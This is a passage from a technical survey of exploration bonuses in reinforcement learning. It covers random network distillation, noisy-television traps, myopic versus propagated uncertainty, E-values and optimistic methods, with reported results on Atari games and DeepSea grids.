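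The fixed network $f$ is called the target network, although it has nothing to do with the older copy of the weights in TD learning. It turns an observation $x$ into a vector of numbers. A second network $\hat f$, the predictor, receives the same observation and trains by gradient descent on the agent's experience to minimise

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat f(x;\theta) - f(x)\|^2,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the predictor's weights. When the agent arrives at a new observation $x'$, its bonus is the remaining error, $\|\hat f(x';\theta) - f(x')\|^2$. The word "distillation" refers to training one network to copy another.

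If a television switches at random between two pictures, a dynamics model's error never goes away, because the model cannot predict which picture comes next. The predictor in random network distillation only has to learn the target's fixed output for each picture, so the bonus disappears.

In principle, the predictor could learn to copy the target on every possible input, and the bonus would then vanish even in places the agent had never seen. Burda and colleagues tested for this on images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, then measured its error on unseen images of that other digit. The error fell steadily as the number of examples of that digit grew, so ordinary training did not produce a perfect copy. Later theory explains exactly what the error measures for very wide networks.

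The method needs two kinds of normalisation, one of which applies to the inputs. The target's weights never change, so it cannot adapt to the scale of its inputs. If they are badly scaled, its output may hardly vary from one screen to another. Burda and colleagues therefore subtract each pixel's running mean, divide by its running standard deviation and clip the result to between −5 and 5. A random agent plays briefly before training to supply the initial means and standard deviations.

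The bonus needs rescaling too, because prediction errors vary widely between games and during training. Burda and colleagues divide it by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the discounted sums of bonuses. Unlike $1/\sqrt{n}$, the rescaled bonus has no fixed unit, so the same value can represent a large error early in training and a small one later. The agent estimates the value of these bonuses separately from the value of the game's rewards.

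Computing the bonus takes one pass through each of the two networks, far less computation than an ensemble of value networks requires. But like a state count, the bonus depends only on the observation the agent has just reached, not on the policy or what may follow.

### Four sources of error

Burda and colleagues distinguish four sources of prediction error. A lack of similar training data is the source that makes prediction error useful for exploration. The others are randomness in the prediction target, a model that is too weak or lacks necessary information, and an optimiser that fails to find the best predictor the model allows. The three designs remove these unwanted sources to different degrees.

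| Unwanted source | Dynamics error on autoencoder codes | Intrinsic curiosity module | Random network distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Remains | Removed if it is independent of the agent's actions | Removed for any given observation |
| Weak model or missing information | Remains | Remains | Removed |
| Imperfect optimisation | Remains | Remains | Remains |

In random network distillation, the predictor receives the same input as the target network and can be at least as large, so a perfect predictor exists. This removes the error caused by missing information or too small a model. Imperfect optimisation is harder to classify as a fault because the method depends on it. If training always found the perfect copy, there would be no bonus for new observations.

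Random observations can also keep the bonus high because the agent has too little data on each one. An 84 by 84 screen of black and white static has $2^{7056}$ possible pictures, so the agent will practically never see the same one twice. The target's output for each picture is fixed, but because nearly every picture is new, the bonus falls only as far as the predictor generalises from one picture of static to the next.

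Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, observed this failure in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders. They added an action that replaced the next frame with a random photograph, which trapped both agents using random network distillation and agents using the inverse model. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports the same failure when random network distillation receives the television's pixels as input. The protection in the table therefore works against a television with a few channels but is weak against one that can keep showing new pictures.

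### Discounting noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues tried to estimate the unpredictable part of the error and subtract it. Their dynamics model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\hat\sigma^2$ for each pixel of the next screen $s'$. For one pixel, the training loss is

$$\frac{(s'-\mu)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\log\hat\sigma^2,$$

where the constant $\lambda$ controls how readily the model predicts a high variance. A high variance reduces the first term where errors are large, and the second term makes it costly where they are small. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss is lowest when $\hat\sigma^2$ equals the average squared error. The agent receives $(s'-\mu)^2 - \eta\hat\sigma^2$, averaged over pixels, as its bonus. For the black-or-white pixel, the error and the learned variance are both 0.25, so with $\eta = 1$ the bonus is zero.

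This agent did better in both games than agents using random network distillation or the inverse model when the photograph action was available, but those two methods kept their advantage when it was not. Variance estimates can also be wrong on unfamiliar inputs, as Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge. If the model overestimates the variance in a new region, the subtraction makes the agent's bonus for going there too small.

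They also found a natural noisy television in Bank Heist, an Atari game in which a getaway car robs banks in a maze. Each time the car leaves and re-enters the maze, the banks reappear in random places. An agent trained only on the curiosity bonus left and re-entered repeatedly, dropping dynamite whose explosions it could not predict. Its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but it covered less and less of the maze. The agent with the variance subtracted from its bonus covered more of the maze but scored worse. A game score can therefore be a misleading measure of exploration.

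Another approach rewards the fall in prediction error instead of its size, an idea that Schmidhuber proposed in 1991. A familiar place and a screen of static then both earn nothing, because the model doesn't improve in either case. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that there was no computationally feasible way to measure such progress. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) measures it with a second network that learns to predict the error from before the dynamics model's last update. The bonus is that predicted error minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale. The second network is necessary because the difference between two individual errors is noisy and can be negative even when the model has learned something.

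Hou and colleagues compared several methods on a simulated car in a valley, with and without an action that froze the car and returned random observations. They measured the percentage of the state space that each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in prediction error | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Disagreement in an ensemble of dynamics models | 91.2 | 61.0 |
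| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Error minus predicted variance | 33.0 | 13.2 |

The method that rewards progress lost the least coverage under noise, but the ensemble explored more without noise. Under noise, the two methods differed by 6 points, which is small compared with the reported spread of 14.6 points in the progress method's result. The method that subtracts the predicted variance lost 60% of its coverage, which is hard to reconcile with the robustness that Mavor-Parker and colleagues found in their games.

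### Scores on Montezuma's Revenge

Burda and colleagues tested random network distillation on six Atari games with sparse rewards. They trained the agents with PPO, a policy-learning method that, like A3C, does not reuse old experience. They also compared it with a dynamics model that predicted the features a random network computed from the next screen, keeping the rest of the agent unchanged. The standard training run used 128 parallel copies of a game and 1.97 billion frames. The averages appear to come from three runs per game.

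| Game | PPO without a bonus | Dynamics error | Random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

The result on Montezuma's Revenge attracted the most attention. The best earlier average without demonstrations or access to the game's memory was 3,700, and Burda and colleagues believed their method was the first to beat the average human under those conditions. Even without game reward, four of five runs in the best setting reached a best return of 6,700, and one run found 21 of the 24 rooms in the first level.

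The agent using dynamics error scored lower than PPO alone because of another natural noisy television. The environment repeated the previous action with probability 25% to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves, so an agent at the edge of a room could not predict whether its next step would take it into the neighbouring room. The trained agent moved back and forth between two rooms, receiving the prediction error as reward each time.

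Some of the improvement over earlier work came from scale. The pseudo-count agent of Bellemare and colleagues had trained for 100 million frames. Random network distillation reached an average score of 7,570 after 1.6 billion frames with 32 parallel copies of the game, and 10,070 after 16 billion frames with 1,024 copies. One of the 32-copy runs visited all 24 rooms, finished the first level once and scored 17,500.

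Results also varied a great deal between runs, so an average over three runs is a rough figure. When Burda and colleagues repeated one setting with ten random seeds instead of five, performance differed considerably. They suggest that early choices, such as whether the agent leaves the first room to the left or the right, largely determine the outcome, though they had also changed their code between the two experiments.

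Coin-flip networks later did no better on this game, but Hou and colleagues report that their agent began to score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 40 to 50 million. This result is about the speed of early learning, and 20 million steps is a small fraction of the training used for the 2018 scores.

The bonus falls short on the first level, which has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door but works only once, and the last room lies behind two doors. To reach it, the agent has to leave two other doors closed, although they are easier to find and opening them would give an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for saving the keys was too small to outweigh those rewards, so the agent finished the level only rarely, by chance. They conclude that random network distillation handles local choices, such as whether to touch an object,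 but not decisions that the agent has to coordinate over a long time.

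## Why a familiar action can still have an uncertain value

Visit counts, curiosity bonuses and random network distillation measure unfamiliarity in different ways, but none of them accounts for anything beyond the next state. Choshen, Fox and Loewenstein (2018) criticize visit counters for this in *DORA The Explorer*, because an agent that relies on counters and has no model of its environment judges an action only by its immediate outcome. They argue that an action's exploratory value should also include what the agent could learn later on the path that begins with it.

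In one experiment, Choshen and colleagues used a small environment where the best policy is to keep moving east across a bridge. After each episode, they recorded how often the agent had visited each state-action pair and how far its estimated action-value was from the optimal one. For any single pair, the error generally shrank as visits accumulated. But pairs with equal counts had very different errors, so the count alone was a poor guide to how much the agent still had to learn. When they replaced the counts with E-values, scores that also reflect later steps, the errors of all pairs fell on a single curve.

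The evidence comes from one tiny environment, and the measured error is not purely epistemic uncertainty. The experiment used Q-learning, which passes a reward back one step per update, so an estimate can lag behind data the agent already has. The general argument rests instead on what the estimators learn to predict.

### What enters each training loss

In random network distillation, the predictor's target output depends only on the observation. Once the predictor matches that output, the error is zero, regardless of what the agent has yet to discover in later states. The pseudo-count of Bellemare and colleagues is also local, because it depends only on the density model's probability for the observation. The forward model in the curiosity module predicts the features of the next state, so its error covers only one step ahead.

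The target in the TD loss contains another estimate, and each member $k$ of an ensemble uses its own, $Q_k(s',a')$. Suppose a pair always has the same outcome. After many visits the members agree about the reward, and what remains of their disagreement is

$$\mathrm{Var}_k\,Q_k(s,a) \approx \gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}_k\,Q_k(s',a').$$

The same relation holds at each later state-action pair. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a disagreement ten steps ahead still contributes 12% of its variance, or 35% of its standard deviation, to the present estimate.

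The TD loss depends on the policy, through the next action $a'$, and on the discount factor $\gamma$, whereas the losses of the novelty methods depend on neither. The policy affects a novelty score only indirectly, by determining which data the agent collects. Given the same data, the score is the same for every policy the agent might evaluate.

| Estimator | What its score depends on | Do policy and discount enter? |
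|---|---|---|
| Visit count | Number of visits to the state or pair | No |
| Pseudo-count | The density model's probability for the observation, before and after training on it | No |
| Curiosity module | The state, the action and the next state | No |
| Random network distillation | Two networks' outputs for the observation | No |
| Ensemble of value networks | The reward and each member's estimate at the next pair | Yes |

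Neural networks generalise, so data about one observation also change the uncertainty scores of similar observations. This does not make up for leaving out later steps, because an action's value depends on the states that follow it, and these may look quite different from the current one.

Using several networks does not solve the problem either. Zanger and colleagues class ensembles that predict immediate rewards or next states as myopic, just like random network distillation. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017) explain in *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* that even an uncertainty estimate for a value network can be myopic. The usual TD target treats $Q(s',a')$ as known. A method that handles such targets like ordinary labels becomes confident after enough visits, even if the targets were guesses. Moerland and colleagues conclude that an agent should not become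 certain of a state-action pair's value through repeated visits while it is still unsure what to do next.

Moerland and colleagues contrast this with bandits, decision problems that end after one choice. A bandit's rewards come from a fixed distribution, so the only uncertainty is about the immediate outcome. Bonuses for poorly known actions work very well in bandits, but researchers had seldom transferred them to reinforcement learning, perhaps because bandits have no future steps. Moerland and colleagues believed that only Dearden and colleagues (1998) had identified the complication before them. They overlooked at least Meuleau and Bourgine (1999), whose article *Exploration of Multi-State Environments* mentions both local measures and the back-propagation of uncertainty in its subtitle.

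### An illustration with two actions

In a hypothetical example, an agent starts in state $s_0$, where it can take action $L$ or action $R$. It has tried each 100 times. $L$ leads to a state $s_2$ with only one action, which the agent has therefore taken 100 times. $R$ leads to a state $s_1$ with two actions, $a$ and $b$. The agent took $a$ on all 100 visits and has never tried $b$. Every episode ends after the second action.

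The agent knows where each action leads, but it has to learn the average rewards. Before seeing any data, it holds an independent Gaussian belief about each average, with mean 0 and variance 1. Each observed reward has noise with variance 1, so after the agent tries a state-action pair $n$ times, the variance of its belief about that pair's average reward is $1/(n+1)$. The agent has tried every pair 100 times except $b$, which it has never tried. The variance is therefore $1/101$, or about 0.0099, for every pair except $b$, where it is still 1.

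We use this variance as the agent's novelty score. It is an ideal myopic score because it measures exactly how uncertain the immediate reward is. $L$ and $R$ both score 0.0099, and any method based on visit counts would also rate them equally.

The value of $R$ is its average reward plus 0.9 times the average reward of whatever the policy does in $s_1$. The variances of independent quantities add up, and the factor 0.9 enters squared:

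$$\mathrm{Var}\,Q^\pi(s_0,R) = \frac{1}{101} + 0.81 \times \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi \text{ takes } b,\\ 1/101 & \text{if } \pi \text{ takes } a.\end{cases}$$

| First action | Second action | Myopic score of the first action | Variance of its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L$ | The only one available | 0.0099 | 0.018 |
| $R$ | $a$ | 0.0099 | 0.018 |
| $R$ | $b$ | 0.0099 | 0.82 |

If the rewards so far have averaged zero everywhere, there is about a 13% chance that $R$ followed by $b$ is worth more than 1. For $L$, a value of 1 is more than seven standard deviations above the mean. An agent looking for higher rewards should therefore choose $R$, but the score does not favor it.

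More experience with $R$ barely reduces the uncertainty about its value under the policy that takes $b$. After 10,000 tries of $R$, each followed by $a$, the score of $R$ has fallen to 0.0001, but the variance of that value has fallen only from 0.82 to 0.81. A single try of $b$ would have cut the variance to 0.41.

The variance also depends on the policy and the discount, even when the data stay the same. It is 0.21 under a policy that takes $a$ or $b$ with equal probability, and 0.26 if the policy always takes $b$ but the discount is 0.5 instead of 0.9. The score of $R$ is 0.0099 in each case.

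Assuming that transitions are known keeps the arithmetic simple, and in some applications it is realistic. *Count Counts* (2025) makes the same assumption for language models. The uncertainty of a value then comes entirely from uncertain rewards, passed back step by step. If the agent also has to learn where its actions lead, each step adds another source of uncertainty. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues, 2017) includes both sources in what it calls local uncertainty, which an agent can in principle compute separately for each state-action pair. Like the score in the example, local uncertainty leaves out the uncertainty at later steps, which a separate term has to supply.

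### New observations that do not matter

A myopic score can also be high when the value is already certain. Suppose a screen in $s_2$ shows a different picture on each visit, and the agent knows the picture has no effect on rewards. The agent's belief about the value of $L$ does not change, and the variance stays at 0.018. But a counter that treats the picture as part of the state records every visit to $s_2$ as the first. Similarly, a robot that circles a table sees it from a new angle at every step, even if it already knows the values of its actions.

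Some definitions of novelty clearly have no connection to value. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) defines the novelty of a state as the negative logarithm of its share of all visits. A state that accounts for one visit in 10,000 has a novelty of 9.2, regardless of what the agent can do there or what it might gain.

This error differs from the noisy television problem, which is caused by randomness. An agent could in principle learn a fixed but very large collection of pictures, but this would be equally useless. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) notes that uncertainty is not necessarily useful and that people seem to be motivated more by how quickly their uncertainty falls than by the uncertainty itself. Rewarding the fall in uncertainty would keep an agent away from static, but could still lead it to memorise pictures.

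The enemy positions in Montezuma's Revenge, which kept producing new hash codes for Tang and colleagues' agent, show how harmful such distractions can be. An ensemble of value networks does not automatically avoid them, because its members have to learn from data that the pictures are irrelevant. If their random priors respond to every pixel, they may also disagree about a new picture. The advantage of measuring value uncertainty is that this disagreement can disappear once the members learn to ignore the pictures, whereas a count that includes the picture will treat each new one as a first visit however much the agent has learned about rewards.

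An unfamiliar action can likewise be irrelevant to the policy being evaluated. In the example, $b$ has the highest possible score, but the value of $R$ under the policy that takes $a$ does not depend on $b$. Trying $b$ therefore doesn't help an agent learn whether this policy is safe, though it could help an agent find a better one.

### Planning with a myopic score

One could object that an agent can plan ahead even if the score is myopic. The score of 1 for $b$ is correct, and an agent that plans ahead from $s_0$ can find it. Most exploration algorithms with proven guarantees plan with bonuses in this way, as O'Donoghue and colleagues describe.

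MBIE-EB, Strehl and Littman's tabular algorithm, correctly chooses $R$ in the example. Take $\beta = 1$ and average rewards of zero. The untried action $b$ gets the highest possible value, $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, and every other pair gets a bonus of $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. The value of $R$ is then $0.1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.1$, and the value of $L$ is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$. The objection is therefore right about agents with a model, but Choshen and colleagues criticize only agents without one.

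But the plan works only because the table has an entry for $b$ before the agent has taken it. If the table listed only the pairs the agent had tried, $L$ and $R$ would tie at 0.19. A myopic score can therefore guide exploration over many steps if the agent has a current score for every pair its policy might reach, including untried pairs, and sums these scores along the way with the appropriate discount. The total can still overstate the uncertainty of the value, but it does direct the agent towards places it knows little about.

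Deep agents usually fail to meet this condition at the untried pairs. They learn the long-run value of their bonuses from recorded transitions, none of which contains $b$. For a policy that takes $b$, the training target for $R$ therefore includes a network output that no data have corrected. If this output is near zero, $R$ ends up with about $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.1$ while $L$ has 0.19, so passing the scores back makes $R$ look more certain than $L$ when it is actually less certain.

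Zanger and colleagues observed the same shortcoming in a small chain of states. The bonus from random network distillation applies only to transitions in the dataset, so standard learning from it never evaluates the bonus for an untried action. An earlier remedy adds the myopic score of each state-action pair to the output of the network that learns the long-run value of the bonuses. If $b$ has a score of 1, the value of $R$ in the example rises to $0.1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.0$, well above that of $L$. The score must take the action as an input. The original form of random network distillation uses only the observation that the agent has reached, so it cannot score $b$ before the agent tries it.

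The remedy made a large difference in the test with coloured doors, where agents rejected the tasks they were least certain about. The table shows average returns on the smallest and largest grids.

| How the agent rejected tasks | Smallest grid | Largest grid |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| Random network distillation | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| Random network distillation with the remedy | 10.41 | 5.64 |
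| Ensemble of 35 networks with prior functions | 10.58 | 6.53 |

Without the remedy, random network distillation did worse than random rejection on all six grid sizes. A score unrelated to the outcome would have roughly matched random rejection, so the distillation score tended to reject tasks that the agent could have done well. Zanger and colleagues' description of the agent is consistent with either a propagated score or a raw one. If the score was propagated, the calculation for $R$ and $L$ would predict this failure. If it was raw, the result is evidence that unfamiliarity at the start of an episode is a poor predictor of what happens later.

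The problem is less severe when the agent can collect new data. A random move may lead it to try $b$, after which the bonus enters the data and ordinary training can pass it back to $R$. This is one reason random network distillation could do well on Montezuma's Revenge despite its myopic score. In offline learning, the agent cannot try $b$, so the problem remains.

Keeping the scores current also causes problems, because a bonus shrinks each time the agent repeats a transition, while standard value learning assumes that a transition's average reward stays the same. An agent with a model can recompute every bonus and solve for the values again at each step, but Choshen and colleagues point out that an agent without a model cannot.

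Propagating uncertainty was still difficult in 2026. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) write that even a well-behaved local uncertainty estimate is not enough for exploration unless the agent can propagate it reliably over time. They found that ordinary TD training can make this propagation unstable in networks with random prior functions. The difference between the prior's outputs at successive state-action pairs acts like noise added to the reward, and bootstrapping spreads that noise through the value estimates.

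## Learning a second value function from the bonus, 2018–2020

The most common way to make a bonus account for later steps is to treat it as a reward. TD learning then passes it back to earlier actions, as it does with the rewards of the task. If $i$ is the bonus for a transition from $s$ to $s'$, the agent trains a second value function $B$ towards the target

$$y = i + \gamma B(s',a').$$

$B(s,a)$ estimates the discounted sum of the bonuses that the agent will collect after taking $a$ in $s$. It therefore depends on the policy and the discount factor, even though the individual bonuses do not. A critic is a network that estimates values, so $B$ is a novelty critic. Some agents, such as the pseudo-count agent of Bellemare and colleagues, instead add the bonus to the game's reward and train one critic on the sum. An agent with a separate novelty critic can use novelty to choose actions without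 letting the bonus distort the values it learns for the task.

### Two value estimates in random network distillation

The PPO agent that Burda and colleagues used for random network distillation estimates the values of states, not of actions. Since a return is a sum of rewards, the value of a state splits into a part $V_E$ from the game's rewards and a part $V_I$ from the bonuses:

$$V(s) = V_E(s) + V_I(s).$$

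One network has an output for each part, and the agent improves its policy using the total.

The split lets the two parts treat the end of a game differently. $V_E$ estimates a return that stops at "game over", while $V_I$ estimates one that continues into the next game. For example, suppose a jump leads to an unexplored room with probability 20% and otherwise ends the game. The room offers bonuses worth 10, and a safe alternative offers 3. If the novelty return stopped at game over, the jump would be worth only 2, and the agent would avoid it. But after a failed jump, the agent only loses the time it needs to play through familiar rooms again. If the bonuses after a restart are worth 2.5, the jump is worth $0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 2.5 = 4$, which is more than the safe alternative.

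Unlike the sum of bonuses, the sum of the game's own rewards must stop at game over. Otherwise, an agent could collect a reward near the start, end the game on purpose and repeat this forever.

Burda and colleagues tested these choices on Montezuma's Revenge. Agents trained on the bonus alone found more rooms when the novelty return continued from one game to the next. With the game's rewards added, they still found more rooms, but their average score was about the same. When both returns stopped at game over, a single value output did slightly better than two. Separate outputs are therefore useful mainly because they let the two returns follow different rules.

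The score also depended on the discount factors. A reward 200 steps away keeps 13% of its value with $\gamma = 0.99$ and 82% with $\gamma = 0.999$. Raising the discount factor for the game's rewards from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the score. Raising the discount factor for the bonuses as well lowered the score, although agents trained on the bonus alone had found more rooms with the higher discount factor. Burda and colleagues do not explain this contradiction, and with about five runs per setting, it may partly be due to chance.

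Once the agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept doing dangerous things, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that these situations stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. The novelty return may also contribute, since the agent loses little of it by dying.

The value function lets random network distillation account for novelty beyond the next observation. Diaz-Bone and colleagues interpret the method as a simple form of optimistic value learning, in which a single random prior produces the novelty signal and the value function predicts how much novelty the agent will accumulate. They think this helps explain why the method explores well.

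### A reward that shrinks during learning

The critic's estimates lag behind a bonus that shrinks with every visit. For example, the last action of an episode might earn a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ on its $n$th visit. If the critic's estimate starts at zero and moves a tenth of the way to the bonus each time, it rises from 0.10 after the first visit to 0.30 after the eleventh, while the bonus falls from 1 to 0.30. The agent therefore rates the action more highly as it becomes more familiar with it. The delay is longer for actions further from the bonus, because each action's estimate is learned from the estimate for the next step.

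Agents that learn from stored transitions can also replay outdated bonuses. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by recomputing the counts whenever the agent replays a transition.

Burda and colleagues used more data per update to help the policy find bonuses before they disappeared. They ran up to 1,024 copies of the game but kept the predictor's batch size at the level used for 32 copies, so the bonus shrank no faster per update. Agents trained with more copies scored higher after similar numbers of updates, but they had also seen far more of the game. The experiment therefore does not show whether they improved because they used the bonus faster or because more data helps in general.

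### E-values

Choshen and colleagues avoid the shrinking reward by having the agent learn a second set of values, alongside its ordinary action-values, for a copy of the environment in which every reward is zero. The true values in this second set are all zero, but the agent's estimates, called E-values, start at 1 and stay high where experience has not yet corrected them. An E-value therefore indicates how much the agent still has to learn.

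After taking $a$ in $s$, arriving in $s'$ and choosing $a'$ there, the agent updates

$$E(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,E(s,a) + \alpha\,\gamma_E\,E(s',a'),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma_E$ a separate discount factor. This is the SARSA rule, named after the sequence of state, action, reward, state and action that it uses. It is on-policy, which means that it learns about the actions the agent really takes.

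Choshen and colleagues chose this rule so that E-values fall when the agent repeats the same path. If the agent goes round a loop, the highest E-value on the loop must fall, because it moves towards $\gamma_E$ times an E-value that is no higher. Q-learning would use the highest E-value in $s'$ instead of $E(s',a')$, so a single untried action there would keep the target at $\gamma_E$ however often the agent went round.

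With $\gamma_E = 0$, each visit multiplies the E-value by $1-\alpha$. After $n$ visits it is $(1-\alpha)^n, $ so its logarithm to base $1-\alpha$ is the visit count, $n$. With $\gamma_E > 0$, the same logarithm gives a generalised count, which rises more slowly for actions that lead to unexplored states. For example, suppose $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma_E = 0.9$. The first visit to an action that ends the episode lowers its E-value from 1 to 0.90, which counts as one visit. The first visit to an action followed by another untried action lowers it only to $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$, which counts as 0.095 visits.

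Choshen and colleagues checked this behaviour on a tree in which a "start" action leads to a choice of $k$ leaves. The agent visited the leaves in turn, so each full round used the start action $k$ times but raised that action's generalised count by only about one. The count thus measured how thoroughly the agent had explored the part of the tree that the action leads to.

An agent can use generalised counts wherever it would use ordinary ones. Choshen and colleagues tested this on a short version of the bridge environment by adding the inverse of the generalised count to the reward of an agent that otherwise explored by dithering. They tried values of $\gamma_E$ from 0, which gives ordinary counts, to 0.9, and the agent learned faster with higher values.

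On a bridge three times as long, they used the counts to choose actions directly. A softmax policy, for example, gives each action a probability that rises with its estimated value. Their agent divides this probability by the action's generalised count and takes the action with the highest ratio. Untried actions have a count of zero, so they take priority. If the values stay fixed and ordinary counts are used, the agent eventually takes each action as often as the softmax policy would, but in a non-random order. Agents that used E-values were the first to reach low errors. Dithering agents, with or without counts, and an agent that added a standard count bonus to its action-values failed to converge.

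E-values also worked on the Atari game Freeway, where one network learned both sets of values. Choshen and colleagues started its E-values at 0.5 and added $0.05/\sqrt{-\log E}$ to the reward. The agent converged in about 2 million steps, compared with 10 million for the pseudo-count agent of Bellemare and colleagues. But Freeway is only one game, and E-values performed poorly in later tests with neural networks.

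### Actions that the agent has never tried

When a bonus is given as a reward, the agent receives it only after taking an action, so the bonus cannot encourage the agent to take that action for the first time. This is a more basic weakness than the bonus's tendency to shrink.

Rashid and colleagues illustrate this with a single state and two actions, one worth 0.1 and the other worth 1. Both estimates start at zero. The first action the agent takes gets a positive estimate, so an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate never tries the other. Adding a bonus meant to reward unfamiliarity makes this worse, because it raises the estimate of the action the agent has already tried. If the agent takes the poor action and gets a bonus of 1, the estimate of that action moves towards 1.1 while the estimate of the better action stays at zero.

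Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, call the missing property first-visit optimism. They describe reward bonuses as retroactive because these bonuses encourage an agent to return to places where it has already received one.

The problem also spreads to preceding actions. In the earlier example, the agent has tried $L$ and $R$ 100 times each but has never taken $b$ after $R$. For a policy that takes $b$, a critic initialized at zero assigns 0.10 to $R$ and 0.19 to $L$, although the value of $L$ is far more certain.

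E-values also miss $b$, even though they start at 1, because the agent always took $a$ after $R$ and so the on-policy update never used the E-value of $b$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma_E = 0.9$, if an action is taken $n$ times and the same final action always follows, its E-value is $0.9^n(1+0.1n)$. For both $L$ and $R$, $n = 100$, which gives an E-value of 0.0003 and a generalised count of 77. If the update target had used $b$ each time, the E-value of $R$ would still be 0.90, and its generalised count would be about 1 after 100 visits.

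An agent that chooses by generalised counts would not normally end up in this situation, because it would take $b$ the second time it reached $s_1$. The on-policy update causes problems when another policy collects the data, or when the E-values are used only as a reward, as they were on Freeway.

Starting the critic at a high value is a simple solution in a table, where an entry stays high until the agent visits it, but a neural network's predictions change everywhere as it trains. Rashid and colleagues set ten networks to predict about 3 at every input and then trained them on a few points. Away from those points, the predictions moved away from 3 and differed widely between networks. E-values also change in states the agent hasn't visited. In an image-based maze, the network predicting them quickly generalised from visited states to the rest, and the bonus disappeared.

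Wahab and colleagues tested first-visit optimism on DeepSea grids without rewards, where the aim was to visit every cell. They gave each cell its own input, so an agent could not generalise between cells. On the grid of size 50, which has 1,275 reachable cells, every method easily found about 300. An agent with a novelty critic trained on random network distillation found few more after that. Another bonus method, ACB, stopped even earlier, although it computes its bonuses from an ensemble. Bootstrapped DQN with prior functions covered grids of size 30 and 35 but not the larger ones.

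In the same test, another agent added prediction errors directly to its action-values, without passing them back to earlier states. It visited more cells than the agents with novelty critics. On these grids, then, a bonus that included untried actions but extended only one step ahead worked better than a longer-term bonus that left them out. VBE, the method Wahab and colleagues propose, includes untried actions and accounts for later steps, and it covered every grid.

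### Adding optimism for untried actions

Rashid and colleagues keep the bonus in the reward but also add an optimistic term to the network's output:

$$Q^+(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \frac{C}{(N(s,a)+1)^M},$$

where $N(s,a)$ is the visit count and $C$ and $M$ are positive constants. With $C = 1$ and $M = 2$, the term is 1 for an untried action, 0.25 after one visit and 0.0001 after a hundred. Since it does not come from the network, training on other states cannot erase it.

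The agent chooses actions using $Q^+$, whose extra term encourages it to try new actions in its current state. It also uses the highest $Q^+$ in the next state to compute training targets, which encourages it to return to states where untried actions remain. In the example, with $C = 10$ and $M = 2$, $R$ and $L$ get values of 9.1 and 0.19, the same as with MBIE-EB.

For small tables, Rashid and colleagues prove that the method can learn efficiently. If an episode has $H$ steps, there are $S$ states and $A$ actions, and $M \geq 1$, then with probability at least $1-p$ the total reward lost over $T$ steps is at most of the order of

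$$\sqrt{H^4 S A T \log(SAT/p)}.$$

The loss per step therefore tends to zero. They also show that without the optimistic choice of actions, or without the bonus in the reward, the agent probably keeps losing reward at a constant rate in some simple environments.

Rashid and colleagues tested the method on a maze with image inputs, using eight runs per agent. Their agent found the goal, while agents with pseudo-counts, random network distillation, E-values or bootstrapped DQN with priors did not. Removing the optimism from the training target made learning less stable, but the agent still found the goal. That version differed from the unsuccessful pseudo-count agent only in how it chose actions. Much of the benefit therefore came from trying new actions in the current state. The version without the reward bonus did worst of the ablations, although the maze is deterministic and theory suggests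 that the bonus is unnecessary there. They suspect that the bonus makes the learning problem easier.

On Montezuma's Revenge, the agent reliably visited 12 rooms within 50 million frames and scored clearly higher than the other methods, though the test was small, with four runs per agent. The method also needs counts for individual actions, including untried ones, so it has the weaknesses of whatever counting scheme it uses.

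Another solution gives the novelty critic itself a prior. It grew out of work by Zanger, Böhmer and Spaan (2023), in *Diverse Projection Ensembles for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, on small ensembles whose members share a training target. Their disagreement $u(s,a)$ therefore reflects only a one-step error. The paper proves that the total error $w$ in the estimated returns, measured against the estimate on which repeated updates would settle, satisfies

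$$w(s,a) \leq \text{one-step error}(s,a) + c\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[w(s',a')],$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on how the members represent returns. This has the form of a Bellman equation. A critic that receives the one-step errors as rewards can therefore learn an upper bound on the total error, which gives bonus-as-reward learning a firmer basis than analogy with ordinary rewards.

On DeepSea grids up to size 100, an agent with four networks and a learned bonus had a median number of unsuccessful episodes about half that of the other methods, including ensembles of 20. Exploration became much worse when the agent used the disagreement between its networks directly. That version also trained the networks independently, so the lack of propagation may not explain all of the difference.

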